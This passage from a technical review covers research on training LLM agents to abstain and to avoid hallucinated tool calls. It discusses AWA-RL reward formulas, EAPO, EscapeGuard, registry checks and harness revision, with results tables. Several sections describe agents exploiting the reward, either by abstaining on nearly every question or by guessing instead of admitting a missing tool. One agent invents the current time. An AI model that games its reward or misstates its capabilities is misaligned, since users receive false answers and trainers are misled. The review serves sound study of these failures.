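| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

With only 60 pairs, most of these figures could be off by about 10 to 12 points either way. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Mistral Large 3 is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores may not be reliable. Even Astra failed to abstain on 11 of the 60 impossible tasks.

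### Setting the abstention reward question by question

Abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL) was designed for search agents. Zhang and colleagues, who also introduced the RA-F1 score, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining. They first measure how often a model trained without any abstention reward answers each training question correctly. If that success rate is $p$, the base reward for abstaining is

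$$b = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower exponent makes abstaining less rewarding and so encourages the agent to keep searching. The method treats any success rate below 5% as 5%, so that very hard questions don't make abstaining too attractive.

If the agent's chance of success is still $p$, answering is the better choice when $p > 1 - p^{\gamma}$. The table applies this condition to three success rates.

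| Exponent | Base reward if $p$ = 10% | Base reward if $p$ = 50% | Base reward if $p$ = 90% | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues instead compare $p^{\gamma}$ with $1-p^{\gamma}$, but the agent's expected reward for answering is $p$. With an exponent of 0.2, their comparison would favour answering every question, because even a success rate of 5% becomes 0.55. In their experiment, an agent trained with that exponent abstained on about a fifth of questions, which fits a break-even point near 25% better.

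The method then corrects the base reward according to how often the agent is abstaining. The expected abstention rate $m$ is the average base reward in the batch. If the agent's actual rate is $u$, the reward for abstaining becomes

$$r = \begin{cases} b - \dfrac{u-m}{1-m}\,(1+b) & \text{if } u \ge m \\[2ex] b + \dfrac{m-u}{m}\,(1-b) & \text{if } u < m \end{cases}$$

Suppose the expected abstention rate is 20% and a question has a base reward of 0.37. If the agent abstains on 60% of the batch, the reward for abstaining on this question falls to about −0.32. If it abstains on only 10%, the reward rises to 0.68. The method smooths these changes over time so that one unusual batch doesn't alter the reward much.

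Unlike a small fixed reward, this correction addresses abstention collapse. Because GRPO normalises rewards, shrinking the reward for abstaining isn't enough if it stays above zero. In the example, the corrected reward for abstaining becomes negative once the agent abstains on more than about 42% of the batch. Abstaining is then worse than giving a wrong answer, so training pushes the agent back towards answering.

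The correction can also work against the base reward. If every question has a 60% success rate and the exponent is 1, the base reward for abstaining is 0.4 and the expected reward for answering is 0.6, so the agent should answer everything. But the expected abstention rate is also 40%, so if the agent never abstains, the correction raises the reward for abstaining to 1. The rewards for abstaining and answering are equal only when the agent abstains on about 27% of questions, all of which it should have answered. A lower exponent reduces this problem.

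### Results for the search agent

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several facts, using a Wikipedia search tool and up to 20 turns. They applied each method to the original model and to a version first fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. Each cell shows the share of questions the agent answered correctly and the share on which it abstained.

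| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention reward | 49.3% / 1.7% | 55.2% / 1.2% |
| 10% unanswerable questions | 48.3% / 6.0% | 54.5% / 0.1% |
| 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% / 52.2% | 55.7% / 1.8% |
| Fixed reward of 0.05 | 0.0% / 99.9% | not tested |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 0.0% / 92.1% | 48.8% / 23.9% |
| AWA-RL with an exponent of 0.2 | 45.9% / 24.6% | 52.9% / 19.2% |

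When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the original model abstained on more than half of the test questions, while the fine-tuned model almost never did. Replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones had worked well in the mathematics experiments on the hallucination tax, but that result doesn't carry over reliably to search. Putting examples of abstention into the fine-tuning data didn't give much control either. The model abstained on 11% to 13% of questions whether those examples made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

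The effect of the fixed rewards also depended on the starting model. The original model probably found few right answers at first, so abstaining was the easier way to earn reward. The fine-tuned model could already search, and a fixed reward of 0.2 made it cautious without causing collapse.

AWA-RL raised the fine-tuned model's precision from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered its accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%. The trained agent gave 18 fewer answers per 100 questions, but only 2.3 fewer correct ones. In effect, about 13% of the answers it withheld would have been correct, so it was good at choosing when to abstain.

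AWA-RL also did better than a fixed reward at the same abstention rate. A developer could match AWA-RL's rate by sending about 79% of questions to the agent trained with a fixed reward of 0.2 and the rest to the one trained without an abstention reward. That mixture would get about 50.1% right, compared with AWA-RL's 52.9%. But with an exponent of 1, AWA-RL's advantage over a similar mixture of fixed-reward agents shrinks to less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

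Zhang and colleagues didn't test a confidence threshold on the agent trained without an abstention reward. To match AWA-RL, the threshold would have to withhold 18 answers per 100, with no more than 2.3 of them correct. A threshold based on agreement between several sampled answers might come close, but each extra sample can require another long series of searches. Training the agent to abstain could therefore save computation even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

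The reward also has a limitation over many steps because it depends on the question's past success rate, not on what happened in the current search. Suppose the model gets a question right 90% of the time, but this time the search finds nothing and a guess has a 5% chance of being correct. With an exponent of 0.2, the base reward for abstaining is 0.02, so guessing still has a higher expected reward. A reward based on the current evidence would instead encourage the agent to abstain.

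The training signal also included scores from a language-model judge for whether the agent cited the right documents. The researchers normalised each score separately, gave citation coverage more weight than the outcome reward, and then added the scores. This may have helped the agent learn to search, but it also means the break-even points above don't describe everything the agent was trained to do.

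### Unnecessary tool calls

An agent can also call a real, suitable tool when it doesn't need one. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this "tool abuse" and give the example of a 3-billion-parameter model that uses tools for trivial questions after reinforcement learning with them. Unnecessary calls take time and cost money, but the user still gets a real result. Xu and colleagues count some unnecessary calls as hallucinations, so the boundary between tool abuse and hallucination depends on the definition.

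Penalizing every call could stop the agent from using tools on problems that need them. Chen and colleagues' method, efficient agentic policy optimisation (EAPO), tries to penalize only the calls that the agent could have done without:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, at least two of them with tools disabled.
2. The method finds $c_{\min}$, the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt.
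3. It calculates the question's difficulty $d$, which is the share of attempts that failed.
4. It multiplies the reward of an attempt with $c$ calls by $d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})}$. Attempts without calls keep their full reward.

Suppose an agent attempts a question 16 times, and one correct attempt uses no tools while another makes two calls. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, the attempt with two calls keeps about 35% of its reward. If only two succeed, it keeps about 89%. The penalty for extra calls is therefore small on hard questions, where the agent still needs to explore.

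An attempt with a badly formatted tool call gets a reward of −1, but the formula's multiplier shrinks this penalty if the attempt made extra calls. As a side effect, an agent that writes a faulty call on an easy question can lose less by making more calls.

The table compares EAPO with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The maths score is average accuracy over five sets of problems. The factual score is average F1 over four sets of questions, where F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the reference.

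| Training | Maths score | Calls per maths problem | Factual score | Calls per factual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.2 | 0.96 | 46.8 | 2.87 |
| EAPO | 63.5 | 0.99 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

EAPO scored higher on both kinds of task, but it reduced the number of calls only on factual questions. The method also weights certain tokens more heavily according to the model's confidence, and removing that feature lowered the scores. The gains in accuracy therefore can't all come from more selective tool use. Removing the penalty for extra calls raised the average number of calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2, so many of the extra calls were useless.

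These results don't show whether EAPO makes agents more honest when a tool is missing. In the attempts with tools disabled, the model gets a reward for answering correctly from memory but none for admitting that it needs a tool. This could strengthen the habit of guessing when no tool is available. Testing the trained models on requests that require a missing tool would settle the question.

### Errors that return when tool definitions change

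A model that learns to avoid errors with the tools it trained on might still make them with other tools. Qi and colleagues tested five ways of reducing tool hallucination, including Relign, which trains models to request different tools or more information. Three methods retrain the model, and two alter its internal activations as it runs. The researchers set up all five on standard tool definitions, then changed the tools' names, descriptions or arguments.

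The table gives error rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gorilla trains a model on tool documentation, and EscapeGuard is Qi and colleagues' own method. All rows include mistakes in choosing a tool, and the rows with renamed arguments also include mistakes in writing its arguments.

| Tool definitions | Original model | Relign | Gorilla | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.8% | 14.6% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
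| Equivalent tool with another name | 50.4% | 55.2% | 58.9% | 8.6% |
| Rewritten descriptions | 31.6% | 34.1% | 34.5% | 8.0% |
| Renamed arguments | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 29.6% |
| All three changes | 59.6% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 25.4% |
| Similar but unsuitable tools added | 38.0% | 41.3% | 42.3% | 24.4% |
| Average | 41.4% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 17.2% |

On average, the five existing methods cut errors by 7.5 percentage points on the standard definitions but raised them on most of the others. Every method raised the average error rate above the original model's, for both Llama and Qwen3.5-9B. Qi and colleagues call this "hallucination escape".

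Their headline figure makes the effect look larger than it is. They report that the methods "collectively" increased errors by 13.0 points on the other definitions, but that is the sum over five sets, or about 2.6 points per set. The overall averages, which treat all six sets as equally common, rose by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. By these figures, the methods would reduce errors overall if standard definitions accounted for more than about a quarter of an agent's work. A company that trains an agent on its own tools and rarely changes them could still benefit.

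These tests always included a suitable tool, so they measured whether a model chose the right one, not whether it abstained when no tool fit. Relign could therefore score poorly on them even if it had taught the model to abstain.

### Habits of tool choice and EscapeGuard

Qi and colleagues suggest that models have habitual tool choices that can override the list of tools in the prompt. To measure these habits, they removed the list and had six models write tool calls for 300 requests, ten times each. On average, 61% to 78% of a model's ten calls for a request named the same tool. Models with stronger habits made more mistakes when the real list contained an equivalent tool with a different name, but error rates stayed low when the list matched the habit.

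All five existing methods strengthened these habits, by 0.04 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and methods that strengthened them more tended to do worse on changed definitions. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training can change many other things. The methods trained models only on standard definitions. Training on varied names and descriptions might teach a model to read the list, but these experiments don't test that.

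EscapeGuard leaves the model's parameters alone. A small classifier reads the model's activations and estimates the probability $P$ that the model's habit conflicts with the current tools. If $P$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.6, the method increases the model's attention to the tool definitions. Attention scores determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and EscapeGuard changes each relevant score $z$ to

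$$\tilde z = z + \lambda\,\frac{P-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $\lambda$ is 1.8. At $P = 0.8$ the addition is 0.9, which multiplies a token's weight by about 2.5 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The method boosts tool names and descriptions while the model chooses a tool, then the chosen tool's list of arguments while it fills them in.

EscapeGuard reduced errors under all six sets of definitions and added only 4% to 6% to the running time. Drawing the model's attention to the list reduced mistakes, which is better evidence for the proposed cause. But the classifier learned from examples with renamed tools and rewritten descriptions, and EscapeGuard helped most with those same kinds of change. It helped least, by about 13 points, when the researchers added confusingly similar tools. EscapeGuard may therefore have a milder version of the weakness it is meant to fix.

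The method reduced invented argument values by less than one point. It also needs access to the model's activations, so an outside developer can't add it to a model that is available only through a company's servers.

### What a program can check

A program can catch some invented calls without retraining. Before running a call, it looks up the tool in the registry, the list of tools the agent has. It then checks that the call has every required argument and no unsupported ones, and that each value is the right type. The table applies this check to errors like those in earlier sections.

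| Error | Does the check reject it? |
|---|---|
| Calling `get_current_time` when the agent has no such tool | Yes |
| Adding an argument that the tool doesn't accept | Yes |
| Entering "lots" as the amount of a bank transfer | Yes |
| Using a vehicle-routing tool to change a project's end date | No, if the arguments have the right types |
| Making up a user ID in the right format | No |
| Giving a made-up restaurant address without calling a tool | No |

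*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke bad tool calls. The models made 322 calls that broke the registry's rules, and the check against the registry rejected all of them. Iyer acknowledges that this result is true almost by definition, because the same registry determined which calls counted as hallucinations. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how often models make such calls.

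The error rate depended heavily on how the models made their calls. When they wrote calls as ordinary text, between 13% (for Claude Opus 4.8) and 57% of their responses contained an error of this kind. When the interface restricted calls to the listed tools and arguments, the rate was no more than 5% for the stronger models, partly because the Claude models often made no call at all. The number of invented tools fell from 34 to 3. Model size made little difference, and a 675-billion-parameter model did about as badly as models with 7 or 8 billion.

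When an agent draws tools from several providers, two of them may offer different tools with the same name, so the program has to check the provider as well as the tool. Iyer found 154 errors in this setting, some of them from leading models that had made none with a single list of tools.

For an agent that moves money or deletes files, a registry check is an easy way to block malformed or invented calls. But it wouldn't have solved the clock problem, because the made-up time caused the harm, not the call. Rejecting the call and returning an error message lets the model try again, but it may still not state that it has no clock. The check also accepts any well-formed call to an irrelevant tool if that tool is on the list.

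A more elaborate harness can help an agent make those judgements. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, manages its tools and controls when it continues. Luo and colleagues kept GPT-5.6 Luna unchanged and used its failures to revise its harness. The revised harness makes the agent look for evidence that a task is impossible, compare conflicting sources, and check permissions before taking important actions.

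| Harness for GPT-5.6 Luna | Solvable tasks completed | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Original with an instruction to abstain when appropriate | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Revised | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The instruction made the agent more cautious, so it abstained correctly more often but completed fewer tasks. The revised harness improved both measures. It also raised correct abstentions by an average of 15.3 percentage points in 19 other models, and GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 81.7% to 91.7%. Among the 14 models whose costs the researchers measured, the revised harness typically doubled the cost of each task. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna with the revised harness cost about 85% less than GPT-6 Astra with the original harness, and both handled both tasks correctly in 70% of pairs.
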